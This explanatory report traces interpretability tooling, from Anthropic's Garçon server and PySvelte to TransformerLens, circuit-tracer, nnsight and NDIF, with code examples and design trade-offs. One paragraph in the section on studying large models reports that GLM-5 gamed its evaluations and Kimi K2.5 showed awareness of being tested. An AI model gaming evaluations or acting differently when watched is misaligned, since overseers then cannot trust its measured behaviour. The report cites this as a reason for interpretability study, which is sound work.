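# Anthropic's Garçon and the case for interpretability research infrastructure

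## What was Garçon, and how did it work?

Garçon is a software tool that Anthropic built to let its researchers read and change the numbers inside a language model while the model runs. It was built for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its internals. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on 22 December, describes the tool's interface and the reasoning behind it. Anthropic did not publish the code, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, lists Garçon as a closed-source library.

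Garçon addressed the difficulty of studying large models. Researchers already had convenient ways to look inside a model small enough for one graphics processor (GPU), but these methods failed for models that needed several machines. Anthropic wanted to study its largest models too.

### What researchers do to a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. One run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass, and it goes through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately through a large set of units called neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream, a running array of numbers kept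 for each token, and add their results back into it.

An activation is any number or array that the model computes while processing an input. Activations vary with the input, while the model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training.

The simplest thing to do with an activation is to read it, for example by recording how strongly one neuron responds to each word of a prompt. But a neuron can respond to French text without affecting how the model handles French, so researchers also intervene. One intervention is ablation, which means deleting an activation and observing how the output changes. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains that a researcher can set the activation to zero, set it to its average over some body of text, or replace it with its value from a randomly chosen other input. If an activation always lies between 100 and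 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero could then wreck the model's performance on every task, including those to which the neuron contributes nothing specific. Using the average is safer, but it can still produce values that never occur in the model. For example, if a group of activations always lies on a circle, its average is the centre.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, certain attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) supply the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. Nanda notes that when researchers ablate one of these heads, the output of a head in a later layer changes to compensate.

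Activation patching replaces an activation with its counterpart from a different run. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it as running the model on a clean prompt and, at a chosen token, replacing one component's output with the value the same component had on a counterfactual prompt. Nanda describes the reverse, putting the clean value into the corrupted run. His version tests whether that one activation is enough to restore the right answer, while the paper's version tests how much damage its loss does.

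For Nanda's pair of prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", a useful measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". In an invented example, this difference is 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −5 on the Colosseum prompt. A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run, and the difference becomes 4. That activation moved the difference 9 of the 10 points between the two prompts, so it very probably carries the information about which city the landmark is in. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where that information is.

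### Why a notebook is not enough

For a small model, all of this fits in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which a researcher writes code in short cells, runs them one by one and sees each result underneath. The researcher uses hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, a forward hook receives a module (such as a layer), its input and its output. If the hook returns a new value, that value replaces the output for the rest of the forward pass; otherwise the run continues unchanged. This lets a researcher read, ablate or patch activations with a few lines of code.

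This works because the notebook and the model run in the same process on the same computer. Large models don't fit this setup. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an Anthropic paper from the same month as the Garçon post, includes experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 104 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on Nvidia's largest data-centre GPU of that year. Engineers therefore shard such models, splitting each one across several GPUs or machines. Each GPU then holds some of the layers, or a slice of every layer, and a separate process runs each GPU.

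A researcher working in a notebook now has no obvious place to attach the hook, because the activation of interest may be on another machine or split across several. Running the hook takes code that sends it to the right process, keeps all the processes in sync while it runs, and returns the result. No researcher wants to rewrite that code for each experiment, so Elhage and colleagues wrote it once, in Garçon, for any model Anthropic might train.

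### Launching, connecting and probing

Garçon ran the model on a server instead of in the researcher's notebook, which held a small client that sent requests to the server. To start a server, a researcher supplied a name and the path to a saved model in Anthropic's storage. Garçon detected the rest, including the model's configuration and the number of GPUs it needed. Connecting from a notebook or script took one line of code and returned an object, which researchers conventionally gave a name starting with "r" for "remote", such as `rmodel`.

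Researchers could also launch a server from inside a notebook. Garçon named the server after the model's path, so running the same cell again reconnected to the existing server instead of loading a second copy. A server launched this way shut itself down after an hour without use, so researchers had less need to clean up forgotten jobs, which are expensive on multi-GPU machines.

Once connected, a researcher could run a forward pass, the basic operation, which by default returned the logits for every token. The *probe points* were more useful. Each was a named place in the model where a researcher could access a tensor, a grid of numbers with any number of axes. For example, `layers.10.mlp.post_activation` referred to the neurons of layer 10 just after the activation function. The set of probe points depended on the model's architecture and size.

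To use a probe point, a researcher attached a probe, which is Garçon's word for a hook. (Elsewhere in the field, a "probe" usually means a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, which can be called a "trained probe" to avoid confusion.) A probe contained a function that took two arguments, a *save context* (an object for storing data) and the tensor at that point. Following PyTorch's convention, the function could return a tensor to replace the original or return nothing to leave it unchanged.

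Here is a read in that style. It keeps the activations of layer 10's neurons at the last token of a prompt:

```python
POINT = "layers.10.mlp.post_activation"
tokens = rmodel.encode("The Eiffel Tower is in")

def keep_last(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.last = tensor[:, -1, :]   # axes: prompt, token, neuron

probe = rmodel.probe_points[POINT].probe(keep_last)
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[probe])
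saved = rmodel.recordings()[POINT]
```

`keep_last` runs on the server during the forward pass. It returns nothing, so the model's computation continues as usual. The data stays on the server until the last line, where `recordings()` fetches everything the probes have saved as a dictionary keyed by probe point name.

An ablation looks much the same, except that the function returns the tensor it has edited:

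```python
def silence(neuron):
    def edit(save_ctx, tensor):
        tensor[:, :, neuron] = 0
        return tensor
    return edit

probe = rmodel.probe_points[POINT].probe(silence(7))
ablated_logits = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[probe])
```

Comparing `ablated_logits` with the logits from an ordinary forward pass shows what neuron 7 contributed on this prompt. For mean ablation, the researcher replaces the zero with the neuron's average activation. Patching uses the same tools. One pass saves a tensor, and a second pass on the other prompt uses a probe function that returns the saved tensor in place of the new one.

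GPUs and machines don't appear in either example. If two probe points were on different machines, Garçon sent the inputs and gathered the results without the researcher having to know where the probe points were.

Researchers could also run a backward pass with probes attached to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would change a loss function that the researcher supplied. They could fetch the model's weights through names similar to those of the probe points, with a call such as `rmodel.get_parameter("layers.10.mlp.up_proj")`. The weights were already available directly from storage, but having them in the same place as the activations saved a step.

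### Why the interface took this shape

The probe interface is a little clumsy. To see one activation, a researcher has to write a function, attach it, run the model and then fetch the result separately, and the server has to store state between requests. Elhage and colleagues called the design "flexible but somewhat unwieldy". They considered an alternative in which a researcher runs the model first and requests any activation afterwards, but gave three reasons for not building it.

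One was the volume of data. To offer any activation after the fact, the server would have to keep all of them. An invented but realistic model with 64 layers and 32,768 MLP neurons per layer would have about 2.1 million of these neurons. (With the usual proportions, where the residual stream is a quarter as wide as the MLP layer, such a model has about 52 billion parameters.) At two bytes per activation, each token would produce 4.2 MB of neuron activations, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens would produce 8.4 GB, before counting the residual stream or the attention layers. Most experiments need a tiny fraction of this. With probes, the server saved only what somebody had asked for.

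A second aim was to let researchers shrink the data before it left the server. They often want only one token's activations, or a summary number such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which measures the overall size of a set of activations. For the same invented model and prompt, the full tensor for one layer's neurons takes 131 MB, the last token's activations take 66 KB, and a list of L2 norms, one per token, takes 4 KB. Since a probe function could contain any Python code, researchers could reduce the data inside it, as `keep_last` does above.

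The last aim, keeping running totals on the server over many inputs, justifies the design's complexity. Researchers often guess what a neuron does by running a large amount of text through the model and collecting the passages that activate the neuron most. Anthropic did this for the MLP neurons in its models, potentially over millions of examples from the training data. The method has known weaknesses. Nanda calls it "very simple and dumb" and points to work in which different datasets produced different sets of top examples for the same neuron, each with its own clear pattern. Still, it is an easy place to start if the computation is efficient.

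Running a million tokens through the invented model again would produce about 4.2 TB of neuron activations, at 4.2 million bytes per token. Without state on the server, the server would have to send all of that data to the researcher's notebook, where it would be sorted and mostly thrown away.

The alternative is to keep a short list of each neuron's highest activations. Suppose an entry takes 10 bytes, two for the activation and eight to record which token in which text produced it. Ten entries for each of 2.1 million neurons take about 0.21 GB, or 3.3 MB per layer. As each batch of text goes through the model, the probe function at every MLP layer compares the new activations with the lists in its save context. If the lowest activation on a neuron's list is 5.2 and the new batch produces a 6.0, the 6.0 replaces the 5.2. At the end the researcher fetches the lists, which are 20,000 times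 smaller than the raw activations.

The gap widens with more text, because the lists stay the same size. A million examples of 1,000 tokens each would yield 4.2 petabytes of activations, which would take about 39 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The lists would still be 0.21 GB. All these figures are illustrative, but they fit the post's estimate that returning full activations for every example would make this kind of computation "orders of magnitude slower".

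Anthropic built a simpler wrapper, `easy_garcon`, on top of the full interface for the common case in which a researcher wants to look at the model's activations on a single text. It could do less than the full interface but was sufficient for many experiments. The team thought of probes as a kind of assembly language, the low-level code that programmers seldom write by hand, and expected to build more layers like `easy_garcon` as they learned which patterns recurred.

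### How the server worked

Garçon itself was around 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems for training and running models across many machines. A lab without such systems would have had to write far more code.

The server ran one process per GPU. One of these, "rank 0", listened for requests from clients and broadcast each one to the other processes, and all of them then executed it together. They had to stay in step because the GPUs in a sharded model constantly exchange partial results. If one process fell out of step, the others would wait for data that never came. When a request required returning data to the researcher, the processes gathered it at rank 0.

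Python's standard method for packing up objects, pickle, wasn't enough to send probe functions to the server, because it stores only a function's name and the file that defines it. A function like `silence(7)`, which a researcher has just written in a notebook, isn't in any file on the server. Garçon therefore used a library called cloudpickle, which packs up the function's code along with any values it depends on, here the number 7. This let researchers write probes that did almost anything. It also let anyone with a connection run any code on the server, which is a tolerable risk among colleagues but much less so among strangers.

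The designers put flexibility slightly ahead of speed. Experiments often involved tens of gigabytes of data, so Garçon sent large tensors by a more direct route than it used for ordinary Python objects. The server also kept each connection's recordings separate, so several researchers could use one loaded model without mixing up their results.

### Use inside Anthropic

Elhage and colleagues report that, by the time of their post, Anthropic was using Garçon for essentially all of its interpretability work, and other teams were using it occasionally to explore models. This is the builders' own account and gives no user counts or timings, but it is more than routine self-praise because it describes a use they had not planned for. Researchers used Garçon even for models that would have fit in a notebook, partly because the interface was the same everywhere and partly because it reduced waiting.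 Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU is slow, so a long-running server with a popular model already in memory shortened the "time to first plot", the delay between starting an experiment and seeing its first result.

Garçon also appears in Anthropic's recruiting. An undated advert for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists it first among its representative projects, ahead of pipelines for collecting and analysing activations at large scale. Another undated advert on Anthropic's website gives "Building Garcon" as an example of the work. The adverts suggest that Anthropic was still developing the tool when it wrote them, though neither indicates how much Garçon had changed since 2021.

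Anthropic hoped that other labs would find its description of Garçon useful. It thought the value lay less in the particular interface than in the general approach, and in how the tool had changed the way the interpretability team worked with Anthropic's models and with the rest of the company. It offered to talk with anyone at another lab who wanted to build something similar, because its own implementation was closely tied to its model code and infrastructure.

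## How did researchers outside Anthropic get similar tools?

Anthropic kept Garçon's code internal, so other researchers could read about the tool but not install it. Anthropic did publish a companion library, PySvelte, which draws interactive graphics of a model's internals. Its README opens with a notice that the library is unsupported and serves as an example of one way to solve a problem. Anthropic archived the repository, making it read-only, on 23 December 2021, the day after the Garçon post.

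### PySvelte and the tools that followed it

Researchers build and train neural networks in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are HTML, CSS and JavaScript. On a 500-token prompt, a single attention head produces a grid of 250,000 numbers showing how much each token attends to every other token. The natural way to explore that grid is to hover over a token and see which earlier tokens it attends to. This interface is routine for a web developer to build but awkward to make with a Python plotting library, and few researchers are fluent in both Python and web development.

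Svelte is a framework for building web pages out of components, each a file containing markup, code and a list of inputs. PySvelte turned each component into a Python function, so one person who knew web development could supply graphics to a whole team. If a colleague saved a component as `src/Heatmap.svelte` with the inputs `tokens` and `values`, a researcher could write `pysvelte.Heatmap(tokens=words, values=scores)` in a notebook. PySvelte compiled the component into ordinary web code, converted the Python data, including NumPy's numerical arrays, into JavaScript equivalents, and displayed the graphic under the cell. Inputs had to be named because matching them by position would break whenever someone edited the component. A `.publish()` method saved the graphic as a web page that colleagues could open.

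PySvelte suited Anthropic better than it suited anyone else. Compiling a component required Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and PySvelte had no setup file for Python's installer. That made it hard to install in places like Colab, Google's hosted notebook service, where many independent researchers work. To publish pages, each user had to write functions for their own storage system in a file called `config.py`. The public version included only one real visualization, for attention patterns.

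CircuitsVis, by Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, offers the same convenience with less to install. Its repository dates from November 2022, according to ecosyste.ms' *CircuitsVis* entry. Its components use React, a more common web framework, and each has a matching Python function. The README of TransformerLens' *CircuitsVis* gives a one-line installation, `pip install circuitsvis`. The Python functions load precompiled components from the web, so only people writing new visualizations need Node.js.

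Anthropic's most recent tool of this kind is HeadVis. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, use it to study what attention heads do across a large body of text. They found that one head, which Anthropic had previously studied for counting the characters in a line, also links the two parts of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Anthropic released the code, *headvis*, much as it had released PySvelte, as an unmaintained reference implementation with a Svelte front end. The Python files for computing the data are skeletons, and Anthropic suggests that users ask Claude to complete them. This time an outside group, Neuronpedia, has removed most of that work by hosting the tool for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads on its website for exploring the insides of models, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

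### TransformerLens

A visualization library still needs a tool to get the activations out of the model. Nanda, the second author of the Garçon post, wrote one called TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its README, he recalls trying to do independent research and becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Very little software existed for examining models' internals, although there was excellent software for using models, such as the library from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, and good software for training them. Nanda writes that Garçon's interface heavily inspired the core features of TransformerLens, and credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with showing the value of good infrastructure for exploratory research.

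Nanda reproduced Garçon's interface without its server. TransformerLens runs the model in the same process as the notebook, so it doesn't need a system for coordinating GPUs, but it suits only models of modest size. Nanda didn't consider this a great loss because he thought many important open problems could be solved with a small model in a Colab notebook. He wrote in the version 1 README that he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research would "feel like play". Garçon's builders had wanted a short time to first plot for much the same reason.

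Here are the two experiments from the previous section, reading layer 10's neurons and silencing neuron 7, in TransformerLens:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
POINT = "blocks.10.mlp.hook_post"
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in"

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
saved = cache[POINT][:, -1, :]      # axes: prompt, token, neuron

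def silence(activation, hook):
    activation[:, :, 7] = 0
    return activation

ablated_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[(POINT, silence)])
```

The named *hook points* correspond to Garçon's probe points, and hook functions follow the same return convention as probe functions. `run_with_hooks` does what Garçon's `forward` does with probes attached. The save context isn't essential here, because a function running inside the notebook can store its results in an ordinary variable.

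`run_with_cache` runs the model and saves its activations to inspect later. Elhage and colleagues decided against this kind of interface, partly because of the volume of data, but the volume is hardly a problem for a small model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. At four bytes per activation, the longest prompt it accepts, 1,024 tokens, produces only 151 MB of neuron activations. Attention patterns and the residual stream add to that, but a single GPU can hold it all. For larger models, a researcher can pass a filter to cache only certain hook points.

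Researchers soon used the library for a range of projects, none of which needed anything like Garçon's multi-GPU server. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for the components responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Janiak traced how a four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions.

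### One implementation for every model

Developers of openly available language models name the parts, arrange the weights and place the normalization steps in different ways. Nanda dealt with this by writing one transformer, `HookedTransformer`, with enough settings to imitate many GPT-style models. Loading a model meant copying its published weights into this standard form. Researchers could then run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model name in the code.

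Whoever maintained the library had to translate each new architecture into the standard form, and a subtle mistake could produce a model that ran without errors but computed something slightly different from the original. Nanda warned that all the settings made the code hard to read, and recommended that newcomers start with a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2.

By default, `HookedTransformer` simplified the weights as well. Most of the simplifications concern layer normalization, a step that keeps a model's numbers in a stable range. Whenever an attention or MLP layer reads a token's residual stream, the model first subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result x. The model then multiplies each entry of x by a learned scale, γ, and adds a learned shift, β. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b comes next, so together the two steps compute

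W(γ⊙x + β) + b

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by γ in this way is the same as multiplying by diag(γ), the matrix with γ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Expanding the bracket gives

W(γ⊙x + β) + b = (W·diag(γ))x + (Wβ + b)

The right-hand side is a single linear layer, with weights W′ = W·diag(γ) and bias b′ = Wβ + b. TransformerLens computes W′ and b′ once, when it loads the model, and discards γ and β.

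An invented example is a neuron that reads a residual stream with two entries. Its weights are W = (3, 4) and its bias is 1, with γ = (2, 0.5) and β = (1, 0). Folding gives W′ = (6, 2) and b′ = 4. If x = (1, −1), the original calculation gives 3 × 3 + 4 × (−0.5) + 1 = 8, and the folded one gives 6 − 2 + 4 = 8. The neuron responds three times as strongly to the first entry as to the second. This is clear from the folded weights, but the original weights suggest that it responds more to the second, so anyone studying a model through its weights needs the folded version.

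The division by the standard deviation can't be folded away, because it depends on the input. Doubling every entry of the residual stream leaves the normalized result unchanged, whereas a linear layer would double its output. *Further comments*, the notes that accompany the library, suggest that researchers can usually treat the divisor as a constant, but should be more careful when the circuit they are studying supplies a large part of the residual stream.

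The library also made three smaller changes:

- It removed the mean from everything that layers write to the residual stream, since the next normalization would subtract it anyway. The notes admit to some doubt about whether this helps.
- It centred the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, so that the logits average zero. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains, this changes the logits but not the probabilities, and makes it easier to ignore components that merely raise every logit together.
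- It moved a constant that each attention head adds to its output into one bias for the whole layer. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so this constant is the same whatever the head attends to.

These changes help most with direct logit attribution, a method that splits the final logits into the amounts that each head and MLP layer contributed. They also alter the residual stream, the output of each normalization step and the logits, though neuron activations and attention patterns stay the same apart from rounding. A probe trained on the original model's residual stream would therefore receive slightly different inputs in TransformerLens. Many newer models, including Llama, use a normalization variant called RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the mean, so centring their residual stream would change their output.

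### Who maintained it, and who paid

Nanda passed the library to Joseph Bloom. In spring 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer, who began part-time, reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* merging about 30 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from around 20 people in the first month. Many of the requests had been waiting for some time. Missing models were among users' most common complaints. Contributors were unsure how to add a model and had trouble making its logits match those of the Hugging Face version. Meyer listed several possible remedies, including a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, but thought that probably none would be the final solution.

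The plan was now to build the wrapper, and Meyer sought money to finish it on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. He asked for $10,000 to work on it for two months and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have supported his work for the rest of 2025. One commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta and from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Nanda paid for the first two months himself, noting as a conflict of interest that several of his own projects would benefit. Callum McDougall, who wrote a widely used interpretability course with TransformerLens, called this kind of upkeep "a neglected and difficult task". These endorsements come from people who relied on the library, so they are not neutral, but the appeal shows that a library used by hundreds of projects lacked secure funding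 for one engineer at $5,000 a month.

Meyer later reported that donors had funded full-time development to the end of the year. He then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a former colleague, became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson was the fourth person to lead the project in about four years.

### Version 3.0

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the old design beautiful in theory but describes adding new models as the library's biggest pain point. The new version leaves the Hugging Face model unchanged. For each architecture, a piece of code called an adapter identifies the attention layer, the MLP layer and other parts of the model, and attaches hook points with standard names. Writing an adapter takes much less work than rewriting the model, and Larson is building a tool to have Claude draft them.

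| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | One standard reimplementation | The original, wrapped by an adapter |
| Coverage | About two dozen model families at 2.0 | 48 architectures, about 9,000 models |
| Weight simplification | On by default | Off unless requested |
| Splitting a model across GPUs | `n_devices` option | No option |

The older coverage figure is a count of model families and 9,000 is a count of individual models, so the two can't be compared directly. Meyer put the comparable figure for version 2 at 200 models. The maintainers have not checked all 9,000 from end to end, but the library can report whether they have verified a particular model.

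With the simplifications off, activations and logits now match those of the Hugging Face model. Researchers who want the old behaviour, which is still needed for direct logit attribution, can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to fold and centre the weights. Code that uses `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` still works, and the old hook names work alongside the new ones.

TransformerLens regained its multi-GPU option within months. Its migration guide still describes the matter as unsettled, but a newer documentation page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, lists `n_devices` again, along with settings for placing parts of a model on particular GPUs and limiting the memory used on each. Hugging Face's software splits the model across the GPUs.

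Relying on someone else's model code has drawbacks too. `HookedTransformer` could start a forward pass partway through, at a chosen layer, which saves time when an experiment changes only the later layers. The new version can't, because Hugging Face's code controls the order in which the layers run. The standard names also fit some models imperfectly. DeepSeek's recent models use an unusual form of attention and lack several of the usual hook points.

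### circuit-tracer

In 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing, one of its newer research methods. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, two participants in its Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and Neuronpedia hosted an interface for people who didn't want to write code. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built the library, *circuit-tracer*, on TransformerLens. By default, it holds the model in a version of `HookedTransformer`, with all its hooks. An alternative based on the nnsight library handled more models but was slower and still experimental.

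The method starts with transcoders, extra networks trained to reproduce each MLP layer's output using *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so circuit-tracer keeps part of them on disk until needed. For a given prompt, it draws a graph of which features influenced which others and how they led to the predicted word. To make this tractable, it holds the model's attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input then depends linearly on the features before it, so one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

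Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat an Anthropic result on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. When they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. This is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step, though changes this large move the activations well outside their normal range.

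Circuit-tracer could find such circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source software had handled at most 2 billion. Circuit-tracer still had to load the whole model onto a single GPU.

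## How can outside researchers study models too large for one machine?

### Do large models need studying?

Some later work supports Nanda's view that small models are enough for many important problems. One example, from the interpretability company Goodfire's post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic deliberately used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to develop a technique for splitting activations into interpretable features. Goodfire has since applied the same kind of technique to a model with a trillion parameters.

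In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found a wide gap between the models that interpretability researchers study and the best ones available. For 184 papers from the *Primer* survey, they looked up how the largest open model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although better open models were available.

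Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering obstacles may explain part of the gap. Their survey can't confirm this, because a researcher who agrees with Nanda would also choose a small model. Still, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, or at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB each, before anyone runs an experiment on it. Some researchers compromise by using models such as Qwen 2 72B, which are capable for their size but weaker than the largest open models.

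The best reason to study large models is that some behaviours may not occur in small ones. In 2026, Read and colleagues reported that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find these behaviours in smaller models. Size may not be the cause, since the models also differ in their training. But to study what happens inside a model when it recognizes a test, researchers need a model that does so.

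### Sending the experiment to the model

nnsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service, let researchers experiment on a large model without running it themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, presented both at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. As with Garçon, the model stays on a server and the experiment travels to it, but NDIF is open to researchers at many institutions.

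Here are the same two experiments as before, reading layer 10's neurons and silencing neuron 7, in nnsight:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in"

with model.trace(prompt):
    neurons = model.transformer.h[10].mlp.act.output
    saved = neurons[:, -1, :].save()      # axes: prompt, token, neuron

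with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[10].mlp.act.output[:, :, 7] = 0
    ablated_logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The researcher refers to each activation as if it already existed, without writing a hook function. Only values marked with `.save()` remain after the block ends. To run the code on a model that NDIF hosts, the researcher removes `dispatch=True`, which loads the weights locally, and adds `remote=True` to each `trace` call.

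In the published design, nnsight doesn't run the block line by line. It records the operations as an *intervention graph* and executes them later. The starting point is the model's own computation graph, C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that connect values to the operations that use or produce them. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join the graphs:

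- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment's operations.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry values from the experiment back into the model's operations.

In the ablation above, a getter carries layer 10's neuron activations to an operation that sets entry 7 to zero. A setter then feeds the edited activations into the next step of the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher needs two forward passes to read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 5, because layer 10's output depends on layer 5's.

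nnsight could save a graph as a JSON file, a plain-text format, so researchers could store an experiment, share it or send it to NDIF. NDIF keeps each model loaded, splitting the largest across many GPUs. The process for the first shard receives the graph and passes it to the others. Each runs the whole graph on its own slice of the model, and the first gathers the results, much as Garçon's rank 0 did.

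According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is free for researchers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Other researchers can run the same software on their own hardware. NDIF's *NNsight* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models. Outsiders can't use NDIF to look inside closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer this kind of access without giving away their weights.

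### How fast was it?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared nnsight with three other libraries on a single machine with H100 GPUs. The task was to patch activations for 32 sentences in which the model has to supply the right person's name. These are some of the times, in seconds:

| Library | Loading GPT2-XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
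| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |

Patching speeds were nearly the same, except that TransformerLens was slower on GPT2-XL. TransformerLens also took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its standard form. Version 3.0 no longer does this by default, so the loading times apply to the older design. Researchers with enough hardware therefore had little reason to choose nnsight over the others for speed.

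The remote service made more difference. The team ran the same experiments on their own machine and through NDIF, using OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on their own machine rose almost in proportion to model size, while on NDIF it was negligible because the models were already in memory. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each patching experiment, but the remote run was still faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF has a queue for each model, so researchers may also have to wait when it is busy. nnsight lets them bundle several forward passes into one request, so that they queue only once.

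Where an experiment runs can greatly affect its speed, as a comparison of NDIF with Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, shows. Petals spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. To change an activation, the researcher downloads it, edits it and uploads the result. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching activations because it edited them on the server and returned only a summary number. Garçon's probes could also return only a summary.

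Suppose a model has 8,192 numbers per token in its residual stream and runs a batch of 32 20-token prompts. At two bytes per number, one layer's residual stream is 10.5 MB. Sending it both ways takes 0.35 seconds at 60 MB per second, about the speed of the network in the test. Patching 64 layers one at a time would add 22 seconds of data transfer, compared with almost none if the server returns only 32 logit differences.

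### Could Garçon's users share a model?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name Garçon and Petals as the systems most similar to theirs. They claim an important advantage over Garçon in *co-tenancy*, where several users run different experiments on one loaded copy of a model. They write that co-tenancy was unsafe on Garçon because it ran whatever code researchers sent it, so each user had to load a separate copy, which is expensive.

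The nnsight paper's claim that every Garçon user needed a separate copy of the model is very probably wrong. Its source on Garçon is a post by Elhage and colleagues, who built the tool and write that "multiple users may share a server".

The safety concern is still reasonable for a public service, because a Garçon probe could in principle have overwritten the model's weights or read another user's data. Anthropic wasn't running a public service and could rely on trust among colleagues, but NDIF accepts experiments from people its staff have never met.

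The published version of NDIF had several protections. Intervention graphs left the model's own graph unchanged, and users worked with a copy of the parameters and needed the provider's permission to use a restricted model. An intervention graph is also easier to check than a program, because the server can inspect every operation before running any of them.

nnsight has since moved closer to Garçon's approach. By January 2026, it was sending users' functions to the server as source code, packed with cloudpickle, the library Garçon had used. Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) introduced this format in version 0.5.16 to replace bytecode, a compiled form of Python code that can differ between versions of the language. A researcher using Python 3.10 could now send work to a server using 3.11.

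According to the April 2026 guide to NNsight, the newer design extracts the code in the `with` block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. When the code reads layer 10's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, then receives the actual tensor. This lets researchers use ordinary `if` statements, print values and pause in a debugger. But they have to access activations in the order the model computes them. Code that reads layer 5's output after layer 10's fails, because layer 5 has already run.

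Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, released in November 2026, still runs ordinary Python alongside the forward pass. Its release page doesn't specify what the client sends to NDIF, but the page's description fits the code-based design rather than the published graph.

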